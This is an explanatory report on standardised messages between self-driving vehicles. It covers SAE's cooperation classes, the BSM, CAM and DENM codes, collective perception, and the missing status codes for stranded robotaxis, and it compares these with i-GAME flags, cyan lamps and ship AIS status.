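# Standardised communication between self-driving vehicles: fixed status codes and the safety case for cooperative messages

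## What it means for self-driving cars to communicate

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that needs no attentive human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, including steering, braking and monitoring the car's surroundings. Self-driving cars from different companies now share the same streets, and they mostly use their sensors to assess one another, as they do with human drivers.

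Self-driving cars could also exchange messages. Engineers have standardised some and proposed many more. The smallest is a status code, a single value from a short published list, each with one agreed meaning, such as "stopped and unable to move". In the most elaborate proposals, cars negotiate over who goes first or exchange sentences in ordinary language. Which messages cars should exchange, and how much safety those messages would add, depends a good deal on how much a car can already work out on its own.

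### Driving without messages

An ADS perceives, predicts and plans many times a second. The robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles, combines three kinds of sensor for perception. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the shape and distance of objects. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, such as on a traffic light or a temporary sign. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in bad weather. Combining the sensors catches errors that one alone would miss. In an example from Waymo (2021), a stop sign appears in a camera image, and lidar helps to identify it as a reflection in a shop window.

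The software then predicts many possible paths for nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and plans the car's own trajectory. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a learned model generates the trajectory and a separate layer of software on the car checks it. The system also allows for what its sensors cannot detect. If a car overtakes a slow truck and disappears behind it, Waymo's software keeps the hidden car in memory before a lane change. The Waymo car also slows down before a blind bend.

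Sensors measure another vehicle's position and speed, but the software has to infer what that vehicle will do next. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes one method, which treats the other driver's intent as a hidden variable with a few possible values. Each intent has several modes, because a driver who means to yield may brake gently or brake hard. As the other car moves, the software scores how well each mode fits the motion, and the likelihood of an intent is the weighted sum of the likelihoods of its modes. With any such method, evidence builds up only while the manoeuvre unfolds, so little time is left to use the estimate once it becomes reliable.

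Lamps help, since a turn signal usually comes before the turn. But in a preparatory study on coordinated manoeuvres, ETSI (2024), the European telecommunications standards institute, notes that road users set the wrong signal, forget to signal or change their minds. ETSI also lists things that no observer can see, including the other vehicle's route, its physical capabilities and the comfort its occupants expect. Road users compensate for the missing information by driving more slowly and waiting for bigger gaps, which makes traffic less efficient.

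It is harder to say whether the missing information also makes driving much less safe. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a review of about 400 publications, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a vehicle reasoning only from its own viewpoint can miss hidden hazards, misread intent and react too late. They concede that tests of cooperative driving remain concentrated in simulation and curated benchmarks. Waymo, whose system works with on-board sensors and detailed maps, reports a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, and any safety benefit from messages would be in addition to that.

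### Ways of sending a message

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) means direct radio messages between vehicles. Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) also includes messages to and from roadside equipment, pedestrians' devices and networks. In Europe, vehicles and road equipment that exchange standard messages are usually called cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS). Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2661* (2023), users of C-ITS exchange "secured and trusted messages, without any prior knowledge of each other". The lack of prior knowledge causes most of the difficulty, because two cars that meet at a junction may come from rival makers that have never dealt with each other, and each must still interpret the other's messages. A robotaxi that reports only to its own company's control room is connected to a network but cannot communicate with unfamiliar vehicles.

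A broadcast goes to everyone in range and needs no reply. Loke (2018), in *Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, describes an emergency vehicle that sends one message to all the cars around it, each of which must then work out for itself how to help clear a path. The routine broadcast of position, speed and heading, called the Basic Safety Message (BSM) in the United States and the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) in Europe, works the same way. In a two-way exchange, the parties answer each other. Loke's example is a junction controller that collects the position, velocity and destination of each approaching car and sends guidance back. A broadcast is quick, and its sender need not know who is listening, but without replies the sender cannot tell whether anyone received the message or agreed to anything.

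The route a message takes also matters. Direct radio does not need a clear view, so a car can learn of an emergency stop several vehicles ahead even when trucks block its cameras. But both cars need compatible radios, and the first cars to have them will seldom meet another. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) considers relaying messages through the mobile network instead. Many cars already have a mobile connection to their maker's servers, which would save the cost of a second radio. But a message between two brands would then pass from the first car to its maker's server, across to the other maker's server and down to the second car. Häfner, Ott and Schmitt want cars to negotiate a whole manoeuvre in less than a second, because traffic may change too much in a longer time, and they doubt that a chain of company servers can manage it. Servers close to the road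 might be fast enough. A report of a lane closed a mile ahead can tolerate far more delay than an offer to let someone in.

### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts cooperation into four classes in its document J3216. It first issued J3216 in 2020, and the current revision is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). SAE adds that nothing in the document should suggest that automated driving requires cooperation to be safe.

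One example can illustrate all four. A car on an entrance ramp has to merge in front of a car already on the highway.

In status sharing (Class A), the highway car broadcasts its position and speed, and may include those of other vehicles its sensors have detected. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives SAE's description: "Here I am, and here is what I see." The ramp car receives exact figures even if a wall hides the highway car from its sensors, but those figures don't show whether the highway car will make room. As *MIND-CAVs* (2026) notes, the standard broadcasts give a vehicle's current state but not its next manoeuvre.

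With intent sharing (Class B), the highway car announces that it is about to move to the left lane, so the ramp car can speed up and take the space. Under SAE's definition, the sender carries out its plan regardless of how the receiver responds, and the receiver may ignore the information. So if the ramp car announces that it intends to enter, the highway car has no duty to slow down.

Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, simulated almost exactly this situation. The highway car started at 30 metres per second in the lane nearest the ramp and the merging car at 20, with four simulated human drivers around them. In each run the simulator gave the highway car one of four intents at random: carry on, move left, speed up or slow down. The highway car acted on its intent whether or not it shared it, so the two conditions differed only in the information the merging car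 received. The merging car learned its driving policy by trial and error, and it merged more reliably and more efficiently when it received the intent. The setup favoured intent sharing in that the highway car always did what it had announced, whereas real cars sometimes have to change their plans.

With agreement seeking (Class C), the ramp car can propose that the highway car slow a little and let it enter ahead. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) describes this class as "What I want you to do" and intent sharing as "What I plan to do". The highway car may accept, refuse or, in some schemes, make a counter-proposal. It may also answer indirectly by changing the path it already broadcasts, which leaves the ramp car to infer consent. According to Häfner and colleagues, only an explicit exchange lets every party be sure that all have agreed to the same manoeuvre. Even then, SAE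 does not treat an agreement as a guarantee, because circumstances may prevent a car from following the plan. Every participant must keep driving competently whatever the others do, so the ramp car needs room to brake if the gap fails to open.

In prescriptive cooperation (Class D), the receiving car has no choice. For example, a roadside unit directs the highway car to open a gap, and the car does so. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge of this kind, in which roadside equipment gives the instructions and the cars support it by exchanging status or agreement messages. A transport authority may issue such instructions, and a fleet operations centre may issue them to the vehicles it controls. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), the instructions depend only on a prior understanding that the receiver will obey in particular circumstances,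 not on its willingness at the time. ETSI's version is less strict, because it includes a stage in which the sender must persuade the receiving vehicle's software to accept the instruction, and the vehicle checks the information before acting on it. Recent research prototypes use prescription sparingly. In *CoSafe* (2026), a roadside unit collects the planned trajectories of all the automated cars in its area but sends replacement trajectories only to those it flags as unsafe.

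The classes also differ in who can take part. A pedestrian with a suitable device or a car with a human driver can share status, but neither can take part in prescriptive cooperation, because the device does not control what the person does.

### Codes, measurements, plans and commands

J3216 sorts messages by the kind of cooperation they support, not by what they contain. Four kinds of content are easy to confuse.

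| Content | Example | What the receiver still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Speed: 0 metres per second | Why the car has stopped, and for how long |
| Status code | "Stopped and unable to move" | Whether the code is correct, and how to get past |
| Plan | The car's trajectory over the next few seconds | Whether the car will keep to it |
| Command | "Open a gap for the merging car" | Whether the sender has the authority to give it |

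A car reports a speed of zero whether it is waiting at a red light, picking up a passenger or stuck with a dead motor. The driver behind should wait in the first case, may want to pass in the second and must find a way round in the third. A status code gives the reason for the stop, which the sending vehicle is usually best placed to determine. The receiver may be unable to check that reason, because its sensors can confirm that the car ahead is stationary, but there may be no outward sign that it is unable to move. A short list of codes will also lack one for any situation that its compilers did not foresee.

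A plan holds much more detail than a status code. ETSI defines a trajectory as a planned path between two waypoints with dynamic information such as heading, time and speed. A receiving vehicle can check a trajectory for conflicts with its own, which it can't do with a status code. But the trajectory's accuracy depends on how well the sender knows its own position, and ETSI warns that a small position error can place the planned manoeuvre in the wrong lane.

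Unlike all of these messages, a command specifies what the receiving car should do. A car that sends "stopped and unable to move" leaves the car behind to decide whether to wait, pass or turn round, but one that sends "do not pass" makes that decision for it. ETSI counts red traffic lights and speed limits as prescriptive messages, and drivers obey them because a public authority backs them. A private car would have no such authority to instruct the cars around it.

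The line between a code and a plan is less sharp, because a short, fixed list of codes with agreed meanings can include values for what a vehicle is about to do. Mahajan and Zhang wrote each intent as a row of five ones and zeros, one for each action open to the car: hold steady, go left, go right, speed up, slow down. The intent to slow down is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Five binary digits allow 32 combinations, of which the experiment used four. A turn signal also communicates intent through a fixed code, with one lamp on each side. Such codes do not specify exactly when the vehicle will act or what path it will take.

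### Minimal risk conditions and safety cases

The code "stopped and unable to move" would help other automated vehicles distinguish a car that is stuck from one that is about to set off. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Waymo's cars carry a second computer that brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. The United Nations' new rules for automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition". AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes this as a safe and controlled state that the vehicle must reach if, for example, a human who should take over does not respond. From outside, a car in this state can look ready to move, so another automated car may wait behind it. If several cars are each waiting for another to move, they deadlock, as has happened with robotaxis in Austin, Texas.

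A message that only helps a car avoid a wait is a convenience, but one that is to count as a safety measure needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they are based on this approach. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules set no single pass mark for performance, so much depends on the quality of the argument.

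Messages complicate that argument because part of the evidence comes from another car. Häfner and colleagues point out that basic V2X messages have so far been used to warn human drivers, and that no automated manoeuvre relies on them alone. Once a car brakes, or does not brake, because of a message, its maker has to account for cases where the message is false, late or missing.

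## The standard messages and the codes they already contain

SAE in the United States and ETSI in Europe have published a large vocabulary for messages between vehicles. The routine broadcast is the BSM in SAE's system and the CAM in ETSI's. For hazards, ETSI defines a separate warning, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), while SAE puts optional event flags inside the BSM. Both bodies have since added a message in which a vehicle reports the objects its sensors detect. Many of the codes were written when every car had a human driver, which limits what a driverless car can do with them.

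### The Basic Safety Message

SAE defines the BSM in J2735, its dictionary of V2X messages. Every BSM begins with the same core fields. A counter and a temporary ID let a receiver put successive messages from one car in order, and a time mark gives the millisecond within the current minute. Latitude, longitude and elevation follow, with an estimate of their accuracy. The motion fields are speed, heading, acceleration along three axes and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning). The remaining fields are the steering-wheel angle, the transmission state, the state of the brakes, and the car's length and width. Unlike a brake lamp, the brake field shows which wheels are braking and whether the anti-lock, traction-control and stability systems are active.

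A BSM gives speed in steps of 0.02 metres per second and heading in steps of 0.0125 degrees. The core fields take up less than 40 bytes in binary form. Optional fields, a digital signature and its certificate bring the total to a few hundred bytes. A car normally sends ten BSMs a second, so at 30 metres per second it moves three metres between messages. It sends fewer when the radio channel is crowded.

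The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, proposed requiring the BSM in all new cars in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), but never adopted the rule. NHTSA put the radio's range at 300 metres or more, nearly double the detection distance of some sensors of the time. It also argued that the BSM supplies facts that a radar or camera cannot measure, such as whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal. That argument is weaker for a driverless car, which may brake without anyone touching a pedal, but its control system has equally early information that the car is about to slow down.

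After the core fields, a car may add a second part. This can hold the path it has just driven, a simple prediction of its path, the state of its lamps and a set of event flags. J2735's 2016 edition has twelve working flags, each a single bit:

- hazard lights on, lights changed, or wipers changed
- anti-lock brakes, traction control or stability control active
- hard braking, meaning a deceleration of more than 0.4 g (about 4 metres per second squared)
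- stop-line violation
- hazardous materials on board
- flat tyre
- disabled vehicle
- airbag deployment

The "disabled vehicle" flag is close to the code "stopped and unable to move", but it is a single bit and can't give the reason. SAE also lets senders choose whether to use the flags, so a missing flag doesn't mean the car is in working order. J2735 has a separate optional field for disabled vehicles, with codes that traffic authorities use in incident reports. These distinguish, for example, a stalled vehicle from an abandoned one or one on fire.

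### The Cooperative Awareness Message

The CAM carries much the same measurements, but it groups them in containers that go out at different rates. Under ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), every CAM from a vehicle has a basic container and a high-frequency container. The basic container gives an identifier, the type of sender and its latest position. The high-frequency container gives the vehicle's heading, speed, length, width, longitudinal acceleration, yaw rate, path curvature and driving direction (forwards or backwards). Lane position and steering-wheel angle are optional.

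For speed, heading and several other measurements, ETSI also asks the sender to state the accuracy at 95 per cent confidence, or to mark it as unavailable. This matters most for position, because first-generation European equipment has reported speed and heading accurately but position with larger errors, particularly along the direction of travel. Such an error could make a stopped car appear to be on the wrong side of a bend.

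Slower-changing facts go out less often. About every half second, the car adds a low-frequency container with its role in traffic, the state of its exterior lights and its recent path. At intervals of ten seconds or more, it adds another with its height, the state of its wipers and any recent intervention by its brake-control systems. Vehicles with a special role add a container of their own. A road-works vehicle can list closed lanes, and an ambulance can report whether its siren is on and request the right of way. An escorting safety car can send the command "no passing" if its certificate permits.

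The 2025 edition added an optional container for the vehicle's predicted path, so a CAM can carry some information about the vehicle's intent as well as its status. ETSI recommends including the container only about once a second.

The BSM keeps a fairly steady rhythm, whereas the timing of CAMs depends on what the car is doing. ETSI sets a minimum of 100 milliseconds and a maximum of one second between messages. Within those limits, the car compares its present state with its previous CAM at least every 100 milliseconds, and it generates a new one if any of these has changed enough:

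- its heading, by more than 4 degrees
- its position, by more than 4 metres
- its speed, by more than 0.5 metres per second

If none of these values has changed enough to trigger a CAM, the car still sends one once a second has passed. A car at a steady 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) covers four metres in 0.29 seconds, so it sends roughly three CAMs a second. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its speed changes by 0.5 metres per second in less than a tenth of a second, and the rate rises to the maximum of ten a second. A stationary car falls back to one a second, but not immediately, because after a change triggers a message, the car normally keeps the shorter interval for three more messages.

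When many stations share the channel, the car's radio management can raise the minimum interval between CAMs to as much as a full second, even during hard braking. Receivers must not forward CAMs, so a car outside direct radio range does not get them. A signed CAM is usually a few hundred bytes, depending on which containers it includes.

### Warnings with a cause and a sub-cause

A CAM describes its sender, while a DENM describes an event that need not involve the sender. ETSI specifies the DENM in *Decentralized Environmental Notification Service* (2024). Under an earlier version, republished by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2015), vehicles, roadside units, personal devices and central systems may all run the service. A traffic control centre could therefore send a warning about a broken-down car that has no radio.

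Two numbers, a cause and a sub-cause, identify the type of event. ETSI treats the sub-cause as optional detail, so the cause must make sense without it. A receiving vehicle that recognises "stationary vehicle" but not the sub-cause can still warn its driver or slow down. Sub-cause 0 means that no further detail is available.

| Cause | Some of its sub-causes |
|---|---|
| 3, roadworks | 4, short-term stationary roadworks; 5, street cleaning |
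| 91, vehicle breakdown | 1, lack of fuel; 2, lack of battery power; 10, vehicle on fire |
| 93, human problem | 1, glycaemia (blood sugar) problem; 2, heart problem |
| 94, stationary vehicle | 1, human problem; 2, vehicle breakdown; 6, vehicle on fire |
| 97, collision risk | 1, longitudinal; 2, crossing; 7, with a motor vehicle |
| 99, dangerous situation | 1, emergency electronic brake engaged; 5, automatic emergency braking engaged |
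| 100, railway level crossing | 2, closed; 5, train approaching |

The values come from a data dictionary that several of the European messages share. ETSI can add to it without disrupting older equipment, because each list runs to 255 and most of the numbers are reserved. The ETSI draft *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS)* (2024) adds codes for "train approaching", a flooded road surface and three phases of roadworks. Adding a sub-cause for an automated vehicle would be the same kind of change.

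The lists also show that codes are hard to keep distinct. A burning car that has stopped in the road fits sub-cause 6 of "stationary vehicle" and sub-cause 10 of "vehicle breakdown". An ordinary breakdown is a cause in its own right and also a sub-cause of "stationary vehicle". Unless makers agree on which code to use, their cars could report the same event with different numbers. Industry profiles, such as those of the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle makers and suppliers, narrow the choice by describing when a car should send each warning.

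A DENM also needs a life cycle, since a hazard can change or disappear. Each warning has an identifier that combines the originating station's number with a sequence number. To update the warning, the sender reuses the identifier with a later reference time, and receivers replace the old version. The sender can cancel its own warning when the hazard has gone, and another authorised station, such as a roadside unit whose camera shows that the lane is clear, can negate it.

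If nobody does either, the warning lapses at the end of its validity period, which is ten minutes unless the sender sets another value. This stops warnings from outlasting their hazards, but a car whose battery dies can no longer renew its warning, which may then lapse while the car is still in the road.

The sender limits where a warning applies by giving the event's position, the distance within which it matters and the direction of the traffic it concerns. ETSI defines eight options for the distance, from under 50 metres to over 10 kilometres. The sender can also include traces, which are lists of points along the roads leading to the event. A receiver can compare its own route with a trace to work out whether it is approaching the hazard or driving on a parallel road. Stations may relay DENMs, unlike CAMs, so a warning can reach cars well beyond the original sender's radio range. The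 size of a DENM depends on how many traces and optional details it includes.

### Reporting what the sensors detect

The messages described so far come either from the vehicle they describe or from someone who already knows about the hazard. Most cars and most pedestrians have no V2V radio, but an equipped vehicle or roadside unit can report them in a collective perception message. The American counterpart is SAE's sensor data sharing message.

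The message contains a time, a reference position, details of the sender's sensors and a list of perceived objects. ETSI's dictionary describes an object by its position and motion relative to the reference point, with optional details such as orientation, dimensions and the lanes it occupies. An overall quality score runs from 0 for no confidence to 15 for full confidence. The sender can also describe the region its sensors cover, which a receiver needs to tell an empty stretch of road from one the sensors do not reach.

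Vehicles generate these messages between one and ten times a second. They leave some objects out of each message because a longer list makes the message larger. Under a typical rule, which uses the CAM's thresholds, a car includes another vehicle if it has just detected that vehicle, if the vehicle has moved more than 4 metres or changed its speed or direction enough since the last report, or if a second has passed since that report. Pedestrians and cyclists appear more often because they can change direction quickly. A car may have to send a long list in several parts.

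Shared perception can lead a car to count one detection twice, a problem that doesn't arise when cars report only on themselves. If car A reports a pedestrian and car B passes the report on, car C may treat the two messages as independent evidence, even though only one sensor detected anyone. Alongside radar, lidar and several kinds of camera, ETSI's list of sensor types includes a value for information that the sender has put together from other stations' messages. A receiver can give reports marked with that value less weight, if the sender has set it correctly.

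European researchers have worked on collective perception for years. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *White Paper Connected and Cooperative Automated Driving (CCAD)* (2023) lists eight of the eleven projects it reviews under that heading. But a collective perception message only extends the range of a car's sensors. It can show that a car is stationary in the right-hand lane, but it cannot give the reason for the stop unless the observer has another source for it.

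### Fields about automation

The BSM's core fields and event flags, as SAE standardised them in 2016, do not indicate whether an automated system is driving. ETSI went further with the CAM in February 2025, adding an optional "vehicle movement control" container, which the May 2026 edition keeps. ETSI describes its contents as the positions of the brake and accelerator pedals and the status of the mechanisms that steer the car and control its speed.

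In the draft dictionary behind that container, ETSI makes both pedal positions compulsory whenever a car uses the container, with a value for "unavailable" that would suit a robotaxi without pedals. An optional field gives the automation level from 0 to 5 on SAE's scale, where 0 means no sustained automation and 5 means that the system can drive wherever a human could. Other optional fields have one bit for each of several assistance systems, including adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic lane changing and assisted parking. A bit of 1 means that the system is engaged. No bit stands for an ADS performing the whole driving task.

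The automation level comes closest, but ETSI's description leaves unclear whether it means what the car can do or what it is doing now. If a private car has a Level 3 system, which drives itself on motorways and hands back to a human elsewhere, one maker might have it send 3 throughout the trip, and another only while the system is in control. A receiver could not tell which meaning the sender was using. For a robotaxi that always drives itself, the ambiguity matters less, but the field is also less useful, because the car would send 4 whether it was driving normally or had been stuck for half an hour.

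The engagement bits are also ambiguous, because a sender sets a bit to 0 when the system is off, when the car does not have the system, or when the information is missing. ETSI defines the brake pedal bit as indicating that the driver is stepping on the pedal, so a driverless car that brakes hard through its own electronics would correctly leave that bit at 0. Receivers would have to rely on the car's speed and acceleration instead.

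In its labels for how a vehicle will use a path or area, the draft dictionary also adds one for driving with an active driver-assistance or automated-driving system. Unlike the automation level, this label refers to a system in use, but it covers both a human driving with cruise control and a car with nobody at the wheel. The CAM's vehicle roles include "taxi" but have no separate value for a driverless one.

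### A driverless car stopped past a bend

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 20 metres per second on a two-lane road. Just past a bend, its ADS encounters a fault it cannot resolve, so the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stops in its lane after a little over three seconds and switches on its hazard lights. A second driverless car is 200 metres behind, travelling at the same speed. Its sensors cannot detect the robotaxi around the bend, and it would reach the spot in ten seconds.

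In the American system, the robotaxi sends about thirty BSMs while it brakes. They report its falling speed and, if its maker supports the flags, include the one for hard braking. Once stopped, the car reports a speed of zero and sets the hazard-lights flag. It may also set the disabled-vehicle flag and add a code from the incident list. It continues to send up to ten BSMs a second as long as the radio has power and the channel is free. Each receiver must compare the car's position with its own map and route to determine whether the stopped car affects it.

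In the European system, the CAMs also reach ten a second during braking, then fall to one a second, with speed again reported as zero. ETSI codes hazard lights as left and right turn signals on together. The robotaxi also sends a DENM with cause 94, "stationary vehicle", and might set the distance to "less than 500 metres". Oncoming traffic needs the warning as well as traffic coming up behind, because cars that pull out to pass will enter the oncoming lane.

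The DENM can include how long the car has been stationary, as one of four values: less than one minute, less than two minutes, less than fifteen minutes, or fifteen minutes or more. The robotaxi updates the warning as each limit passes and cancels the warning if it drives off.

| What the following car needs to know | BSM | CAM and DENM |
|---|---|---|
| A car is stationary past the bend | Position; speed 0 | Position; speed 0; cause 94 |
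| Its hazard lights are on | Hazard-lights flag | Both turn signals on |
| It cannot continue | Disabled-vehicle flag, if the maker uses it | Sub-cause 2, "vehicle breakdown", if that is the reason |
| How long it has been there | No field; the receiver must keep count | One of four steps |
| Whether an ADS was driving | No field | Automation level, with an unclear meaning |
| Whether it is waiting for remote help | No field | No field |

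The European codes fit well if the motor has failed. The robotaxi sends 94 with sub-cause 2, and it makes little difference to other traffic that no human was driving. The codes fit much less well if the car is mechanically sound but its software cannot work out how to proceed. "Vehicle breakdown" would be misleading, and "human problem" would be wrong because its own sub-causes include blood sugar and heart trouble. The remaining values cover a crash, a public-transport stop, dangerous goods and fire, so the robotaxi is left with sub-cause 0, which is accurate but gives no reason. The American flag covers both mechanical and software failures, so it cannot distinguish them.

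A stationary vehicle can use an optional field of the DENM to report the number of people on board. A value of zero would show that nobody is there to take the wheel, but a robotaxi with two passengers in the back seat would send the same number as an ordinary car with a driver and one passenger.

The following car needs none of this to avoid a crash. It can slow down if it receives the robotaxi's position and speed of zero several seconds before the bend, and either system can supply these if the radio signal gets round the bend. The missing information matters a few seconds later, when the car has stopped behind the robotaxi and has to choose between waiting and passing. If the robotaxi is waiting for a remote operator's advice, it may set off just as the car behind pulls out to pass it.

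## Proposals for a short fixed list of status codes

No one appears to have published a developed proposal for a short list of status codes for driverless cars, with codes, definitions and reasons. Such a list could include a code for robotaxis waiting for remote help, which they now lack. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that the industry had no standard for how driverless cars should signal their intentions, and no agreement that they would have to. Axios' *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars* (2021) described companies exploring standard lights and sounds, but these were intended for people.

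A handful of partial schemes exist. The i-GAME research project defined flags for other cars' software to read. Ford's light signals and the cyan lamp that American regulators proposed in October 2026 are meant for people. Ships and aircraft have also used short code lists for decades, with some well-known failures.

### i-GAME's flags, which machines read

i-GAME was a European project behind the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, a competition in the Netherlands in May 2016. Its engineers first tried to make do with the standard messages. As van de Sluis, Baijer and colleagues (2015), in *Proposal for extended message set for supervised automated driving*, explain, the CAM had no field for pairing one car with another, and the DENM had very little room for a value such as "safe to merge". So they wrote a third message for cooperative lane changes. Much of it consists of measurements and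 control settings, but it also has several discrete fields.

| Field | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Merge request | 0 or 1 | 1: the sender requests a merge |
| Safe to merge | 0 or 1 | 1: the merge can safely start |
| Merging | 0 or 1 | 1: the gaps are open and the sender is ready to merge |
| Head, tail | 0 or 1 each | 1: the sender is first, or last, in its platoon |
| Intention | 1, 2 or 3 | Straight on, left or right |
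| Pair acknowledge | 0 or 1 | 1: acknowledged (not used in 2016) |

The merging flags were for a motorway scenario in which roadworks close the left lane. Two platoons, or strings of cars that follow each other under automatic control, drive side by side and slow to 40 kilometres per hour. A pace car at the head of the left platoon sends the merge request. Each car in the right lane then picks the nearest car ahead of it in the left lane as its partner, broadcasts that car's ID and drops back to open a gap. The first car in the left lane also opens a gap between itself and the car it will follow. When both gaps are ready, the first car's partner in the right lane sets "safe to merge". The merging car passes the head flag to the car behind it and changes lane, and the new head can start merging before the first has finished.

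The flags make sense only alongside the partners' IDs. In *Cooperative Automated Maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge*, Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues (2017) point out that several cars might answer a merge request with "safe to merge" at once, which could confuse the cars trying to merge. The protocol avoids this by naming each car's partner and letting only the head of the left platoon start a merge. Each ID takes 32 bits, far more than the flag itself.

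ERTICO's *Halmstad Team Sweden won Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that ten European teams competed on the A270 between Helmond and Eindhoven. Each team could design its own controller, much as rival car makers would, as long as it supported the common protocol. According to Applus IDIADA's *The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge*, the winner was supposed to be the team that best helped the others complete the manoeuvres, rather than the team with the most robust car. Ploeg and colleagues concluded that a shared protocol above separate controllers was viable.

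This is good evidence that independent teams can implement the same small set of flags, but weaker evidence that flags alone are enough. The scenarios needed more than 40 data items, and cars sent position and speed 25 times a second, two and a half times the normal maximum for a CAM. Pace cars set the starting positions, and every vehicle was cooperative. At the junction, the organisers fixed the crossing order beforehand and gave each team the road geometry, so the vehicles never had to use the three-value intention field to decide who went first.

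The specification also has two small problems that a longer-lived standard would have to fix. The name of the "merging" flag suggests a lane change in progress, but its definition is "merge ready". A programmer who went by the name would set the flag later than one who went by the definition. The intention field has no value for "undecided" or "unavailable", so a car whose software had not yet chosen a route would have to send a false value or omit the whole message.

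i-GAME's emergency-vehicle demonstration gave all the cars the same rule, whereas Loke's example leaves each car to work out its own response. The emergency vehicle broadcasts the number of the lane it needs. Cars in that lane or to the right of it move right, and cars to the left of it move left, which clears about a lane and a half. The lane number is a very short code, and it works only because the rule for responding to it is also standard.

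### Ford's lights and the cyan lamp, which people read

Pedestrians often look for a driver's glance or wave before they step into the road, and a driverless car can give neither. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent from the project that became Waymo, describes a car that detects a pedestrian about to cross, decides how to respond and signals what it is doing through a sign, lights or a loudspeaker. The patent covers a wide range of devices but does not define a fixed list of messages.

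Ford did fix one. In 2017 it worked with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on a white light bar at the top of a van's windscreen, with three signals:

- yielding: two lights moving from side to side
- driving itself: a steady light
- about to start: a rapidly blinking light

The van looked driverless, but a human drove it disguised as an empty car seat while cameras recorded how people nearby reacted. The team drove about 1,800 miles in northern Virginia and collected more than 150 hours of data. Ford's announcement of the study gave these totals but did not compare how people behaved with and without the lights, so the totals are not evidence that the signals made anyone safer. Ford later reported that, in virtual-reality tests, people needed about two exposures to learn one signal and between five and ten to learn all three.

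Every pedestrian has to learn each new light pattern, which is a reason to keep the list short for human readers. This reason doesn't apply to vehicles. A car maker can load eight codes or eight hundred into a fleet with one software update, so a short machine-readable list needs a different justification.

The cyan lamp conveys a single status code. NHTSA published its proposal for the lamp on 23 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reports that the lamps are meant to help police and other road users tell self-driving cars from those with human drivers. A common standard would also prevent a mix of different lights that might confuse or distract people.

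The draft sets unusually clear conditions for switching the lamps on and off. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, they light up only while the automated system is driving and nobody has to monitor the road, and they go out as soon as a human has to monitor it again. They stay steady and all switch together, so a manufacturer can't add meanings by flashing some of them. A car would have one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground. Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lights of this kind in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Public comments closed on 25 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting*, and a final rule could take several months or more.

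The lamp is meant for people, but another car's camera could also detect it. A lit lamp would show that an ADS is driving, which the CAM's automation fields leave unclear. But the lamps would be optional, so an unlit car might have a human driver or be a robotaxi whose maker chose not to fit them. A lit lamp also looks the same whether a robotaxi is waiting at a red light or cannot work out how to proceed.

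### Ships' status and aircraft emergency codes

Ships broadcast their position, speed and identity through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Each position report also includes a four-bit navigational status, with values such as 0 for "under way using engine", 1 for "at anchor", 5 for "moored" and 6 for "aground". Value 2, "not under command", is close to a car's "stopped and unable to move". The international collision regulations define a vessel not under command as one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. Most other vessels must keep out of its way.

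The navigational status that ships broadcast has been unreliable in practice. Harati-Mokhtari, Wall and colleagues (2007) found in *Automatic Identification System (AIS)* that about 30 per cent of the ships they examined showed the wrong status. Position and speed come from instruments, but the crew normally sets the status by hand. If nobody changes it when the ship leaves port, the ship continues to broadcast "moored" even when travelling at 15 knots.

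A car's software could set its own status, which removes the most common cause of such errors. Some errors would remain, because a programmer can forget a condition, and the mistake would then appear in every car with the same software. Receivers can catch some false values by comparing them with speed. For example, "moored" is plainly wrong for a ship moving at 15 knots. But radar cannot show whether a drifting ship is disabled or has stopped its engine on purpose, or whether a stationary car is broken down or parked.

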